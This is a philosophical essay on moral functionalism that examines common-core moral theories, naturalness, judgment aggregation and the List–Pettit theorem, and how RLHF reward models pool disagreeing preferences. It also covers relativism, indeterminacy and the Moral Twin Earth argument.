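1. It is right to help one's relatives, unless fairness or the elders' wishes favour a different act.
2. It is right to divide things fairly, unless the needs of relatives or the elders' wishes favour a different act.
3. It is right to do as the elders ask, unless the needs of relatives or fairness favour a different act.

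Each village also has a fourth clause about what to do when these values conflict. Relatives come first in the hill village, fairness in the river village, and elders in the forest village.

A widow has a spare field to lend for a year. Her nephew wants it, a family with no land needs it most, and the elders have asked her to lend it to the ferryman. Three properties fit the shared clauses, but they give different answers about the field:

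| Candidate for "right" | Clauses 1 to 3 | Who should get the field | Whose fourth clause it fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| puts relatives first in a conflict | fits | the nephew | hill village |
| puts fairness first in a conflict | fits | the landless family | river village |
| puts elders first in a conflict | fits | the ferryman | forest village |

Of 100 cases that the villagers might face, say 80 involve no conflict between the values. The core settles these because all three properties give the same answer. In the other 20, as with the field, each value favours a different act, so the core does not settle them. Learning more about the field would not help, since the villagers already agree on the facts. These 20 cases therefore fall outside the periphery that Robinson describes, where the core and the facts together determine who is mistaken.

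The table also leaves out most of the candidate properties, since a property could put relatives first in some of the hard cases and fairness or the elders first in others. If we count properties by their verdicts on the 100 cases, and allow only acts that one of the three values favours, 3²⁰ properties (about 3.5 billion) fit the core.

Elliott and Isserow argue that the more alike two communities' moral theories are, the more likely it is that one property is the best deserver for both. This is plausible when the best deserver would fail to satisfy the disputed clause anyway. But each of these villages has a property that fits all four of its clauses, so its people have no reason to settle for one that fits only three. Elliott and Isserow's argument also concerns full theories, so it is a reason to keep the disputed clauses rather than cut the theories down to a core.

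### Choosing the most natural property

Philosophers have looked for something besides a theory's clauses that could select one realizer. The best-known proposal is Lewis's reply to Hilary Putnam, who argued that almost any theory is true on countless interpretations of its words. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) argued that some properties are more eligible than others for words to refer to, because they mark real similarities between things. He and others call these properties more natural. Dorr and Hawthorne explain in *Naturalness* that Lewis would count being negatively charged as much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon.

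Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis ranked the class of silver things above the class of metal things, and both above the class of green things. He proposed that the correct interpretation of a theory strikes the best balance between making the theory true and giving its words natural referents.

All the realizers of a common core make it equally true, so only naturalness could separate them. Naturalness would plausibly rule out nearly all of the 3.5 billion realizers. A property that puts relatives first when someone lends a field and elders first when someone lends a boat is a jumble, like the property of being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. The three properties in the table are tidier, and none is obviously the most natural. Biologists can define kinship by descent, so someone might choose the property that puts relatives first, but that would be a strange reason to conclude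 that the river villagers are wrong about the field.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, repeats a similar point that the philosopher Matti Eklund makes about taste. In his example, two communities use "tasty" for different foods. One community's word happens to pick out a more natural property, because its members like food that contains a certain chemical element. We should not conclude from this that they have better taste.

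Clarke-Doane turns this into a dilemma. If naturalness has no bearing on what people ought to do, learning which property is more natural does not help anyone decide how to act. If it does have a bearing, another community could have its own rival standard of naturalness, and people would have to choose between the standards. His argument is about action, and he allows that naturalness might still determine what "ought" refers to, so a moral functionalist could keep it as part of a theory of reference. But the widow could learn that "right" refers to putting relatives first and still reasonably wonder why that should affect who gets her field.

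It is also doubtful that any moral property is natural enough for the job. According to *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz 2006), Lewis expected fundamental physics to discover the natural properties. Physicists are unlikely to discover rightness. The best hope is a property that is more natural than its rivals. *The Eligibility of Rule Utilitarianism* (Mokriski 2020) defends the candidate offered by rule utilitarians, who think that an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. Mokriski argues that a property's naturalness can outweigh some conflict with people's considered judgments, and that this favours rule utilitarianism.

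If Mokriski is right, moral words might have a single referent after all, but it could be one that none of the three villages would have chosen. A common core makes this more likely, because it has fewer judgments that a natural property could conflict with. The core includes no judgments about the 20 hard cases, so the answers to those would depend entirely on naturalness.

The philosopher Sharon Street describes two communities whose words for "good" refer to different properties. Timothy Williamson replies in *Good as Usual* (2025), the book that Clarke-Doane discusses, that each property needs only to be natural enough for its own community's attitudes to pick it out. Both communities could then be saying true things about different properties while still disagreeing about whose property is more natural. Naturalness may therefore help explain how each village's word refers to something,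 without making the three villages' words refer to the same thing.

Lewis may not have held the view that philosophers usually credit him with. Schwarz argues that Lewis gave naturalness only a small and indirect role in the meaning of words, and explained meaning mostly by speakers' conventions about when to utter a sentence. Schwarz sees little point in stipulating that the correct interpretation is the most natural one, and asks why it should not be the second-most natural. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* also argues against the usual reading. Moral functionalists can still adopt the proposal, but they need a reason other than Lewis's authority.

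### Settling for partial answers

Many words are useful even though it is sometimes unclear whether they apply. Robinson mentions a colleague who saw two brothers marry one woman in northern China. English speakers can call this a marriage, although they may argue about whether other arrangements count. If "right" is similar, the common core could be good enough, since it would give the villagers the same subject and the same answer in 80 cases out of 100. A villager who calls one of the 80 acts right then says something that holds for every candidate in the table, whether "right" refers to all three properties or to none.

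But people do not argue equally about all cases. If the villagers argued about every hard case and only a tenth of the easy ones, they would have 28 arguments, and the core would leave 20 of them unsettled. Robinson makes a related objection to the idea that today's moral words are vague wherever future moral communities would differ. Those communities would probably differ over the questions people today disagree about most deeply.

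The villagers also would not accept the core as a complete account of rightness. Robinson compares this to a philosopher who does not believe in magic and revises the folk theory of witches by leaving out the spells. The revised theory might fit some harmless women with an interest in herbs, but it would be a mistake to call them witches, because people who believe in witches never thought that theory was correct. Similarly, people in the hill village accept each clause of the core, but they also think that the widow should favour her nephew. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since magic is central to being a witch and a rule for breaking ties may be less central to being right. How harsh it is depends on how much the villagers care about the fourth clause.

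### Shared rules for settling conflicts

A defender of the common core might say that it contains more than the villagers' three clauses, because every community may also accept higher-order clauses about how to settle conflicts between values. The villages might all agree, for instance, that people should hear both sides, treat similar cases alike and think again if their principles and verdicts do not match. Jackson relies on something like this when he says that people are committed to resolving moral disagreements by critical reflection.

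These clauses would rule out some realizers. The requirement to treat similar cases alike probably excludes most of the 3.5 billion jumbled properties, but not the three in the table, because each treats similar cases alike in its own way. A stronger rule, such as deciding as someone with no family ties would, might exclude two of the three. But the hill villagers could object that this rule already assumes relatives do not come first, and if they rejected it, it would not be in the common core.

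Communities could also accept the same words but apply them differently. The forest villagers might agree that people should reflect carefully, but think that careful reflection includes asking the elders. Robinson argues that a shared commitment to reflection does not give people a shared moral concept if they disagree about what counts as reflecting well. Jackson himself wrote that what critical reflection involves in detail is "a matter of considerable debate".

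Robinson also doubts that such a general commitment could override people's current opinions. An author may write in a preface that some claims in the book are surely false and still be committed to each claim. Similarly, a hill villager can admit that reflection might change her mind and still mean it when she says that favouring the nephew is right.

A shared method with enough content to choose between the villages could exist. But most of the cross-cultural studies asked people for verdicts or values, not for the rules they would use to settle a conflict. Curry's team, for example, could not measure how societies settled conflicts. Researchers would need to find such a method in every community before moral functionalists could rely on it.

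### How thin the core would be

The existing evidence suggests some candidates for the core. Most are input clauses, and nearly all need a qualification such as "typically" or "other things being equal":

- Unprovoked violence, theft and cheating are wrong, at least when the victim belongs to one's own group.
- Self-defence makes hitting someone less bad.
- It is better to save more lives than fewer.
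- Helping relatives, returning favours and the other kinds of cooperation in Curry's study are good.

Fessler's findings about reputation suggest a shared internal clause linking judgments of acts to judgments of people. The evidence for an output clause, which links moral judgments to conduct, is weaker, although most moral functionalists would expect every community to have one.

This core does not settle whether eating the family dog is wrong, how much an accident excuses, whether outsiders' property counts, or which value wins in a conflict. Some of these gaps exist because many communities have rules about food, sex and the dead that other communities lack, not because shared values conflict. A real core might therefore settle fewer than 80 cases in 100, but nobody has a list of cases from which to estimate the figure.

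The core would also fit several of the properties that moral philosophers argue about. Theft within a group usually lowers total happiness, breaks the group's customs and damages cooperation, so "theft is typically wrong" does not help choose between these properties. The trolley results could be more useful, because they count against a theory based only on total happiness. But it is uncertain whether people in every small-scale society would distinguish diverting the trolley with a switch from pushing someone in front of it.

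Even these candidates may not qualify if "every community" is read strictly. If each of 256 societies had a 99% chance of accepting any given clause on a list of 100, and their answers were independent, only about eight clauses would be accepted everywhere, since 0.99²⁵⁶ is roughly 0.08. Real societies influence one another and may reject many of the same clauses, so more than eight would probably be accepted everywhere, but the number could not rise as researchers added communities.

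Jackson's moral communities make this worse, because they need not be whole societies. A group of utilitarians who see no special duty to relatives could count as one, and their dissent would remove the clause about relatives from the core for everybody. Researchers could keep the clause by ignoring very small communities or requiring only near-universal agreement, but they would then have to decide how many dissenters it takes to remove a clause.

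## What a majority view would pick out

A common core loses a clause as soon as one community rejects it. Researchers could instead keep every clause that more than half of people accept, even if some communities reject it. This would give them a much fuller theory, perhaps with clauses about food, sex and what to do when values conflict.

Similarly, Elliott and Isserow seem to prefer an account on which folk morality consists of the principles that best explain how people, meaning all human beings, are disposed to think and act "on average". Nobody has to believe all of these principles, just as no family has 1.8 children. This allows for disagreement but leaves open how to work out the average. The obvious method is to hold a vote on each clause.

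### Majorities that contradict each other

Imagine a town with equal numbers of farmers, fishers and weavers, who vote on three claims:

- (p) Whatever harms group harmony is wrong.
- (q) Publicly correcting a superior harms group harmony.
- (r) Publicly correcting a superior is wrong.

| | p | q | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farmers | accept | accept | accept |
| Fishers | accept | reject | reject |
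| Weavers | reject | accept | reject |
| Majority | accept | accept | reject |

Each trade has a consistent view. The fishers think that correcting a superior does no harm, and the weavers think that harming harmony is sometimes all right. But the majority view is inconsistent, because it includes p and q, which together imply r, and two-thirds of the town rejects r.

Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts. One majority of judges can find that a contract was valid, and a different majority that the defendant broke it, even though most judges think the defendant should win. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give a more extreme example. Three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss of pay is bearable. Yet all three vote against buying it,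 because each rejects a different one of those points. If folk morality contained every principle that a majority accepts, and everything that follows from those principles, it could include a principle that nobody accepts.

### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They considered every possible rule for turning individual views into a group view that meets three conditions:

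- *Universal domain.* The rule works for any combination of individual views, as long as each person's view is complete, consistent and includes whatever follows from it.
- *Anonymity.* Everyone counts equally, so the result stays the same if people swap views.
- *Systematicity.* The group's view on each claim depends only on what people think of that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

According to the theorem, no such rule can guarantee a group view that is itself complete and consistent and includes everything that follows from it. This holds for any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent claims, A and B, along with "A and B" and "not both A and B".

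The proof is short for three people. Suppose Ann accepts both A and B, Ben accepts only A, and Cat accepts only B. Then A, B and "not both A and B" each have two supporters. Given anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept all three claims or reject all three. It contradicts itself if it accepts them, and also if it rejects them, because completeness then requires it to accept "A and B" after rejecting A and B separately.

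The Pettit in the theorem's name is Philip Pettit, who developed moral functionalism with Jackson. The theorem does not refute moral functionalism, because that view does not require finding folk morality by voting on clauses. But researchers who want to build a shared theory from survey answers or text will have to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions.

One of several options List and Pettit discuss is to require more than a simple majority. With k claims, the group view is sure to be consistent if each accepted claim has the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the people. For a folk morality with 100 clauses, each accepted clause would need the support of more than 99% of people. The accepted clauses would then be nearly a common core again, with the many realizers that a common core has.

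Another option is to vote only on some of the claims and deduce the rest. If the town votes on p and q, it must conclude that correcting a superior is wrong, whatever most people think of r. List and Pettit see no independent way to tell which claims should come first. Jackson usually trusts verdicts on cases more than stated principles, which favours keeping the town's rejection of r, but that rejection alone does not settle whether to give up p or q.

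Voting also works if people can be placed along a line so that, for every claim, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The majority view is then the view of the person in the middle. Real moralities probably don't line up this way, since even countries did not fit on a single line from traditional to modern.

### Three equally small repairs

The Ramsey sentence for the town's majority view would be: there is a property x such that whatever harms harmony has x, and publicly correcting a superior harms harmony but does not have x. Unlike a common core, which has too many realizers, this theory can have none, because publicly correcting a superior would have to both have x and lack it.

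Moral functionalists can fall back on the best deserver, but only if one candidate comes closest. The smallest repair is to reverse one of the majority's three judgments. Reversing r gives the farmers' view, reversing q gives the fishers', and reversing p gives the weavers'. Each repair overrules two-thirds of the town on one claim and yields a theory that agrees with five of the nine judgments in the table, so the three are tied. Choosing one means choosing whose morality defines "wrong" for everybody. Looking for the principles that best explain people's judgments, as Elliott and Isserow suggest, would avoid the contradiction but could end in the same tie.

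Facts might help here, because q, the claim that correcting a superior harms harmony, is not a moral claim. If q is false, the fishers are right, and one property can satisfy both p and the rejection of r. If q is true, the fishers are mistaken, but the farmers' and weavers' views remain tied.

No fact would break a tie between purely moral priorities. Suppose the three villages that disagreed about the widow's field each rank all three values:

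| Village | Comes first | Comes next | Comes last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hill | relatives | fairness | elders |
| River | fairness | elders | relatives |
| Forest | elders | relatives | fairness |

Of the three villages, two put relatives before fairness, two put fairness before elders, and two put elders before relatives. These majority preferences are circular, so they don't form a ranking. Reversing any one of them produces the ranking that one of the villages holds.

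### Counting people or counting text

Even when the majority view is consistent, it depends on what researchers count. In this imaginary country, only the city people put fairness before kin:

| Group | Share of people | Share of text | Comes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City people | 20% | 60% | fairness |
| Farmers | 40% | 25% | kin |
| Herders | 40% | 15% | kin |

In this country, 80% of people put kin first, but fairness comes first in 60% of the text because the average city dweller writes eight times as much as the average herder. If "right" refers to whatever fits the majority view, a widow should lend her field to her nephew if we count people, and to the landless family if we count text. Real gaps in text per person can be larger, like the one between German and Arabic speakers in Common Crawl.

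Counting people seems fairer, because writing a lot does not give anyone more authority over what "right" means. Researchers who had only the text could correct for how much each group writes by giving each herder's page eight times the weight of a city page. They would have to know who wrote each page, though, and any peculiarity in the few pages by herders would also count eight times as much. Counting people has the odd consequence that "right" could eventually refer to something else, without anyone changing their mind, if city people had far more children than everyone else.

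### What training does to disagreement

A language model trained only to predict text does not have to choose a majority view. It can continue a herder's letter by putting kin first and a city newspaper's editorial by putting fairness first. If nothing in the prompt indicates who is writing, it should express each view about as often as that view appears in similar text.

Later training can merge these views. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The usual formula, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is

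P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

where u(a) is the score of answer a. Each answer gets one score, whoever is judging. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out, this treats people who disagree as noisy witnesses to a single shared opinion.

Developers then adjust the language model towards high-scoring answers. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^βu, where u is the answer's score and β controls how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a model puts fairness first in 60% of its answers and kin first in 40%, and 73% of the judges prefer the answer that puts kin first. This gives the kin answer a score one point higher. With β = 1, the model will put kin first 64% of the time, and with β = 3, 93% of the time. At β = 3, the model gives the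 fairness answer only 7% of the time, although 27% of the judges prefer it.

The people judging may also be atypical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a model trained on the pooled choices of an unrepresentative group of contractors does not reflect society's preferences.

### A voting system for car crashes

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to combine moral opinions. It used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 users of the Moral Machine. The researchers used each user's answers, about 14 on average, to estimate how much weight that user gave to 23 features of a crash. They then averaged these weights into a single set, which a car could use to score its options in a split second.

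Because this system gives every option one score, it cannot produce a circular ranking like that of the three villages. The averaged weights may not match any one person's, which makes the system almost a literal version of Elliott and Isserow's suggestion. Noothigattu and colleagues found that its choices matched the results of simulated votes among the users' estimated models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. Averaging therefore rarely changed the outcome, but the test could not show whether the estimates were accurate, let alone whether the choices were right. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged that 14 answers might be too few, and asked whether sex and profession should count at all.

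*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) highlights the step from describing opinions to acting on them. Edmond Awad said the Moral Machine was meant to be purely descriptive, but he also co-wrote the voting proposal.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, modelled how averaging affects minorities, using a population with two groups, each with its own set of weights. Even if everyone is honest, the minority wins a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population. If the groups agree about half of all possible cases, a minority of 20% wins about 16% of the disputes. If they agree about only one case in six, it wins about 6%. This is still better than a separate vote on each case, which the minority would always lose. But groups can exaggerate their views to pull the average towards them. Feffer and colleagues proved that if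 the exaggeration settles into a stable pattern, the majority wins every dispute.

### Pooled preferences and the Borda count

Training a reward model on pooled choices is a kind of vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others in a comparison.

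The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Under these conditions, the scores fit the data best when each answer's average predicted rate of winning equals its actual rate. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted rate, so the highest-scoring answers are those that win most often. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

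A Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60 of 100 judges rank the people to whom the widow should lend her field in this order: her nephew, the landless family, the ferryman. The other 40 rank the landless family first, the ferryman second and the nephew third. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, the landless family beats the nephew by 140 points to 120, even though a majority ranks the nephew first.

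| Answer | Beats nephew | Beats landless family | Beats ferryman | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nephew | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Landless family | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Ferryman | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The landless family gets the highest score, although most judges prefer the nephew to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the ways training on pooled preferences can go wrong. The nephew would have won if the judges had never considered the ferryman. How the group ranks the nephew against the family therefore depends on what people think of the ferryman, which violates systematicity. A moral functionalist who inferred folk morality from such scores would have to accept that what "right" refers to depends partly on which unpopular answers the developers included. Halpern and colleagues add that including several rewordings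 of the same answer can change the scores.

A Borda count also ignores how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students about college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not hear about Pell Grants, which help poor students pay for college. Training on everyone's choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, although the poorer students badly need to know about them.

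Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that merging two standards in one reward model can make it prefer harmful answers more often. They used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on judgments about harm preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 3.7% of the time. When they added judgments about helpfulness, the figure rose to 25.1%. To reduce this, they estimated a range of scores for each answer, which kept disagreement visible, and avoided answers that some standard might rate very badly. One version of this method lowered the figure to 13.4%.

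Later work has shown that the result depends on details of the training. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a true Borda count always respects a unanimous preference. Real reward models, however, compute scores from a formula, which limits the scores they can assign. Earlier researchers had found that a simple weighted sum can score B above A even if everyone prefers A. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy proved that this can also happen with more flexible formulas and with small neural networks. For weighted sums, they showed that spreading the comparisons evenly prevents it under idealized conditions. If such reversals are common in practice, pooled training could lose even clauses that everybody accepts.

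The ranking also depends on which judgments developers keep. Many keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers. According to Halpern and colleagues, the method then ranks answers by the number of head-to-head votes they win, which would put the nephew first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that training also follows the majority on each pair if only one person judges each comparison. But it also cites a result showing that circles like the three villages' become almost certain as the number of judges grows, at least when preferences can take any form.

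*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should draw on voting theory when people disagree. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes that a model should reflect each group's views in proportion to its size, because a single winning answer cannot express a lack of consensus. This might suit a chatbot, but moral functionalists need one property for "right" to refer to, and a model that puts kin first 80% of the time and fairness first 20% of the time does not pick one out.

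### When the minority is right

Any majority view also faces a moral objection. In a society where most people accept slavery, a few abolitionists may be right and everyone else wrong. If "wrong" means whatever most people think is wrong, the abolitionists contradict themselves when they say that slavery is wrong but most people do not think so.

Moral functionalists can reply that wrongness is the property that best fits the folk theory as a whole, even if it doesn't satisfy every clause. If most people in the society also accept that cruelty is wrong and that it is unfair to treat people differently without a good reason, slavery may well have that property. The clause permitting slavery would then be false, and the abolitionists would be right by the standards of a theory that their opponents mostly share. Elliott and Isserow think people will quite likely disagree with their folk morality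 sometimes, and they deny that this stops anyone from having moral thoughts. Jackson and Pettit say that an experiment might reveal how popular utilitarianism is but could not show whether it is true.

This reply is good when the majority's other commitments favour the minority, but it does not help the city people who put fairness before kin. The farmers and herders can hold a consistent theory in which kin come first, and some property may fit every clause of it. The city people would then be mistaken about what is right only because there are fewer of them, and they would be correct if researchers counted text instead of people. A moral functionalist could avoid this by letting the city people's own theory define their word "right", but the country would then have two moralities.

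## Several moralities or no definite reference

If the farmers and the city people each have their own morality, a farmer who says the widow should lend her field to her nephew and a city woman who denies it may both be right. On this view, called relative reference, each community's moral words refer to that community's own best deserver. Tersman (2026) points out in *Notes to Moral Disagreement* that a relativist could insist that such people do not genuinely disagree, because the same sentence has different truth conditions for each of them.

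Alternatively, the farmer and the city woman may share one meaning that is too indefinite to pick out a single property, in which case its reference is indeterminate. Jackson and Pettit allow for this in passing when they wonder whether ethics contains "a degree of indeterminacy".

Moral words may also refer to nothing, as "phlogiston" does. Philosophers call this view the error theory because it implies that anyone who calls an act wrong is in error, even when the act is murder.

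A worldwide scrape of web text could lead to any of these results, depending partly on how researchers process it. If they sort the writers into communities and Ramsify each community's theory separately, they may find several properties, one for each community. If they pool the text and keep only what everyone accepts, they will probably find several properties that fit equally well. If they pool it and keep contradictory clauses, nothing will fit perfectly. Robinson notes that attributing an inconsistent theory to ordinary people means accepting an error theory, and that it will often seem better to remove the inconsistency than to conclude that they are talking about nothing.

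Some philosophers suspect that people use moral words too inconsistently for the words to refer to anything. *Moral Semantics and Empirical Enquiry* (2014) discusses this view, which Don Loeb calls "moral incoherentism". Such inconsistency would be as likely within one person as between people, so sorting writers into communities would not remove it. The cross-cultural studies do not suggest that much inconsistency, at least about theft and unprovoked violence.

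### True on every candidate meaning

Lewis's original rule, that a word with several realizers names nothing, seems too strict for moral words. Under this rule, murder would not be wrong if people's shared theory merely failed to settle whether they may eat dogs.

A common alternative is to check a sentence against each candidate meaning in turn. If it is true on all of them, it is true, and if it is false on all of them, it is false. Otherwise it is neither. Suppose that three properties fit "wrong" equally well, and that the community has a custom against eating dogs:

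| Sentence | "Wrong" = lowers total happiness | "Wrong" = breaks custom | "Wrong" = damages cooperation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stealing a neighbour's winter food is wrong | true | true | true | true |
| Sharing food with a hungry neighbour is wrong | false | false | false | false |
| Eating the family dog after a car has killed it is wrong | false | true | false | neither |

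Oddly, this method makes "Eating the dog is either wrong or not wrong" true, because it is true on every candidate reference for "wrong", even though neither "Eating the dog is wrong" nor "Eating the dog is not wrong" is true.

The last sentence in the table also shows how the three accounts of reference differ. If reference is relative, a man who condemns the family and a student who does not could both be right, whereas if it is indeterminate, neither is right. On the error theory, the student is right that eating the dog was not wrong, but only because nothing is wrong, so she would also be right to say that stealing the winter food was not wrong.

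Robinson argues in *Reflections on Moral Disagreement, Relativism, and Skepticism About Rules* that moral disputes are very different from disputes about vague words. He imagines that Ned objects to Don walking on his hill. Don replies that the gentle slope at the bottom, where the ground rises at 15° or less, is not "on" the hill. The meaning of "hill" does not settle this, but the two men could agree on a boundary and lose nothing. People who disagree about mercy killing are each likely to insist that their view follows from a correct understanding of "wrong", and agreeing on a boundary would not resolve their dispute.

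This is good evidence that people do not treat moral words as indeterminate. They could still be mistaken, since a best deserver need not satisfy every clause of folk morality, and the clause that moral questions always have answers could be one it fails to satisfy. But a moral functionalist who says people are mistaken has to accept that the mistake affects many of the questions they care about most.

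### Robinson's dilemma for Jackson

If reflection does not lead everyone to the same moral views, Jackson would define rightness separately for each moral community. Robinson asks how people alive now are related to these communities, which may never exist.

Perhaps each person already belongs to a moral community, because there is a definite theory that she would eventually reach. Her moral words then mean what that community's words would mean. If she argues about abortion with someone who would reach the same theory, they really disagree, and at least one of them is wrong about what their community would conclude. Someone who would reach a different theory means something else by the same words, so the two of them would not really be disagreeing.

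Robinson mainly objects that nobody could tell these arguments apart. Suppose that 60% of people would end up in one community and 40% in another. If people argued with partners chosen at random, 48% of their arguments would be between members of different communities (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48). Two people who argue about whether a divan is a sofa can discover that they are using a word differently by asking each other what they mean. Asking would not help in a moral argument, because neither person knows which theory she would reach after a debate that has not happened.

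The other possibility is that people do not yet belong to any particular future community. Their present opinions might then determine what their words mean, but mature folk morality would have no role in defining them. Or their words might be vague wherever the future communities would differ, which is probably where people disagree most. Robinson also finds it odd that deep disagreements should make future communities mean different things by their words, but not the people who disagree now.

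A moral functionalist can avoid the dilemma by using the theories people hold today, which researchers can at least study. But those theories already differ, so she would still have to say whether people who hold different ones are disagreeing.

### Moral Twin Earth

Philosophers usually argue for this point with a thought experiment adapted from Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. People there call it "water". If someone from Earth says a glass of XYZ isn't water and someone from Twin Earth says it is, most philosophers think the two speakers are talking about different substances and do not really disagree.

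Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons designed a moral version in the early 1990s. They first aimed it at Richard Boyd's view that a moral word refers to whatever properties causally regulate its use, and later at Jackson, in *Analytical moral functionalism meets moral twin earth* (2009). As Elliott and Isserow reconstruct it, the argument against moral functionalism runs as follows:

1. People on Earth and on Moral Twin Earth use "right", "good" and "obligatory" in very similar ways. On both planets, they use these words to reason about people's well-being, usually act on their judgments, and treat them as especially important.
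2. The two planets' moral theories still differ. Earth's is mainly about good consequences and Twin Earth's is mainly about duties, so different properties fit "obligatory" on each planet.
3. If moral functionalism is true, "obligatory" therefore means something different on each planet.
4. Suppose an Earthling says that giving to charity is obligatory and a Twin Earthling says that it is not. If they mean different things, both may be speaking the truth, and they are talking past each other.
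5. But they seem to have a real disagreement.

Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral functionalism is false.

The first two premises are hard to combine. If the theories are very similar, one property may be the best deserver on both planets, but if they are very different, the two peoples may no longer seem to disagree. Elliott and Isserow imagine a people who call an act "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise, and who expect "obligatory" acts to build muscle. Hardly anyone would think these people disagree with us about morality. Theories in between may satisfy both premises, though, and Elliott and Isserow assume for the sake of argument that some do.

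Other philosophers reject the last premise. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) describes critics who recommend accepting that the two peoples do not disagree, whatever our intuitions. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, reports having no firm intuition about such remote cases. He asks whether ancient Egyptians and Aztecs really disagreed about whether it is "permissible" to remove the heart from a human sacrifice. He also cites surveys in which many ordinary people doubted that members of rival moral communities really disagree. If those surveys are right, the intuition Horgan and Timmons rely on is less widely shared than they suppose.

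### Disagreeing without sharing a meaning

Elliott and Isserow accept that the two peoples may mean different things by "obligatory" and that both may be speaking the truth, but they deny that the two are therefore merely talking past each other. In their view, people disagree when their beliefs conflict, whatever sentences they use to express them.

In one of their examples, Sonya and Kano are due to fight in a tournament match that will start the next time it rains. Kano sees storm clouds to the east and says, "The match will begin soon." Sonya shakes her head and replies, "The wind is blowing from the west." Both statements could be true, since there might be other rain clouds that neither has noticed. But Sonya means that the wind will carry the storm away, and she and Kano clearly disagree about when they will fight.

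Elliott and Isserow think the argument about charity is similar. The Earthling believes that moral obligations usually give people weighty reasons to act, apart from their own interests. She therefore thinks that people ought, all things considered, to give to charity unless doing so would be a great sacrifice. The Twin Earthling thinks the same about what his people call obligations, but does not count charity among them, so he denies that people usually have such weighty reasons to give. Their beliefs conflict, and neither needs the other's moral concepts to disagree. Even a society with no morality could understand weighing one reason against another.

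They then argue that at most one of the two moral theories can be entirely true. If the duties recognized on Earth provide the weightiest reasons apart from self-interest, different duties recognized on Twin Earth cannot also do so.

The reply assumes that both peoples mean the same thing by what someone ought to do "all things considered". A functionalist might want to define that phrase too by its role in a larger folk theory of reasons, and the two planets' larger theories might also differ. Elliott and Isserow answer that these theories would then probably make conflicting claims about facts that can be described without mentioning reasons.

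This answer seems weaker. Robinson points out that Jackson's output clauses are nearly all about what people do when they *judge* an act to be right, not about what right acts cause. "Earthlings tend to do what they call obligatory" and "Twin Earthlings tend to do what they call obligatory" can both be true. The two peoples could therefore agree about how everyone behaves and what charity achieves, and still argue about whether to give.

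Horgan and Timmons also charge that moral functionalism leaves people on the two planets unable to understand each other's moral concepts. Elliott and Isserow reply convincingly that Ramsifying a theory defines its special terms in words that people outside the theory already understand. An Earthling who understands that her own theory describes properties related in one way can understand that another theory describes properties related in a different way. She could explain the Twin Earth theory in English. If she could not, it is hard to see how she could ever question her own theory.

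Even if Elliott and Isserow are right about all of this, they show only that the Earthling and the Twin Earthling can disagree, not that their moral terms share a subject matter. They assume throughout that no one property is the best deserver on both planets. The two speakers disagree about what people have reason to do, but "obligatory" still refers to a different property for each of them.

### Competing for the same consequences

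Robinson draws on the philosopher Michael Dummett in his own account of how people with different moral concepts can disagree. Dummett observed that someone who knows which chess positions count as wins does not understand winning unless she also knows that players are trying to win. Robinson likewise distinguishes the conditions in which people apply a moral concept from the consequences of applying it, which include feelings, attitudes and actions.

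The two people in his euthanasia example apply "wrong" under different conditions, so they may not contradict each other. But both connect the word with the same consequences, such as blaming a doctor who helps a patient die and trying to stop other doctors from doing the same. Their town cannot both blame the doctor and refuse to blame him, so the two concepts compete.

Robinson calls such a dispute a quasi-disagreement if it also cannot be resolved from any neutral standpoint. He doubts that rationality provides one, because people who disagree deeply about morality will probably also disagree about what is rational.

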